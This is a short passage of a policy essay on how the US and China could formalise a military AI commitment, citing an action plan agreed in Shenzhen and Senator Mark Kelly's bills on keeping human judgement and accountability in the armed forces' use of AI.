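If the military commitment were written down, each government could at least cite specific terms when it complained about the other. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and that plan could define the commitment. Domestic law could help too. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces' use of AI. If Congress passed them, Beijing could read the rules and watch whether Congress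 enforced them. Washington would have much less evidence about China's compliance, because no independent legislature or court there can hold the armed forces to such a promise.
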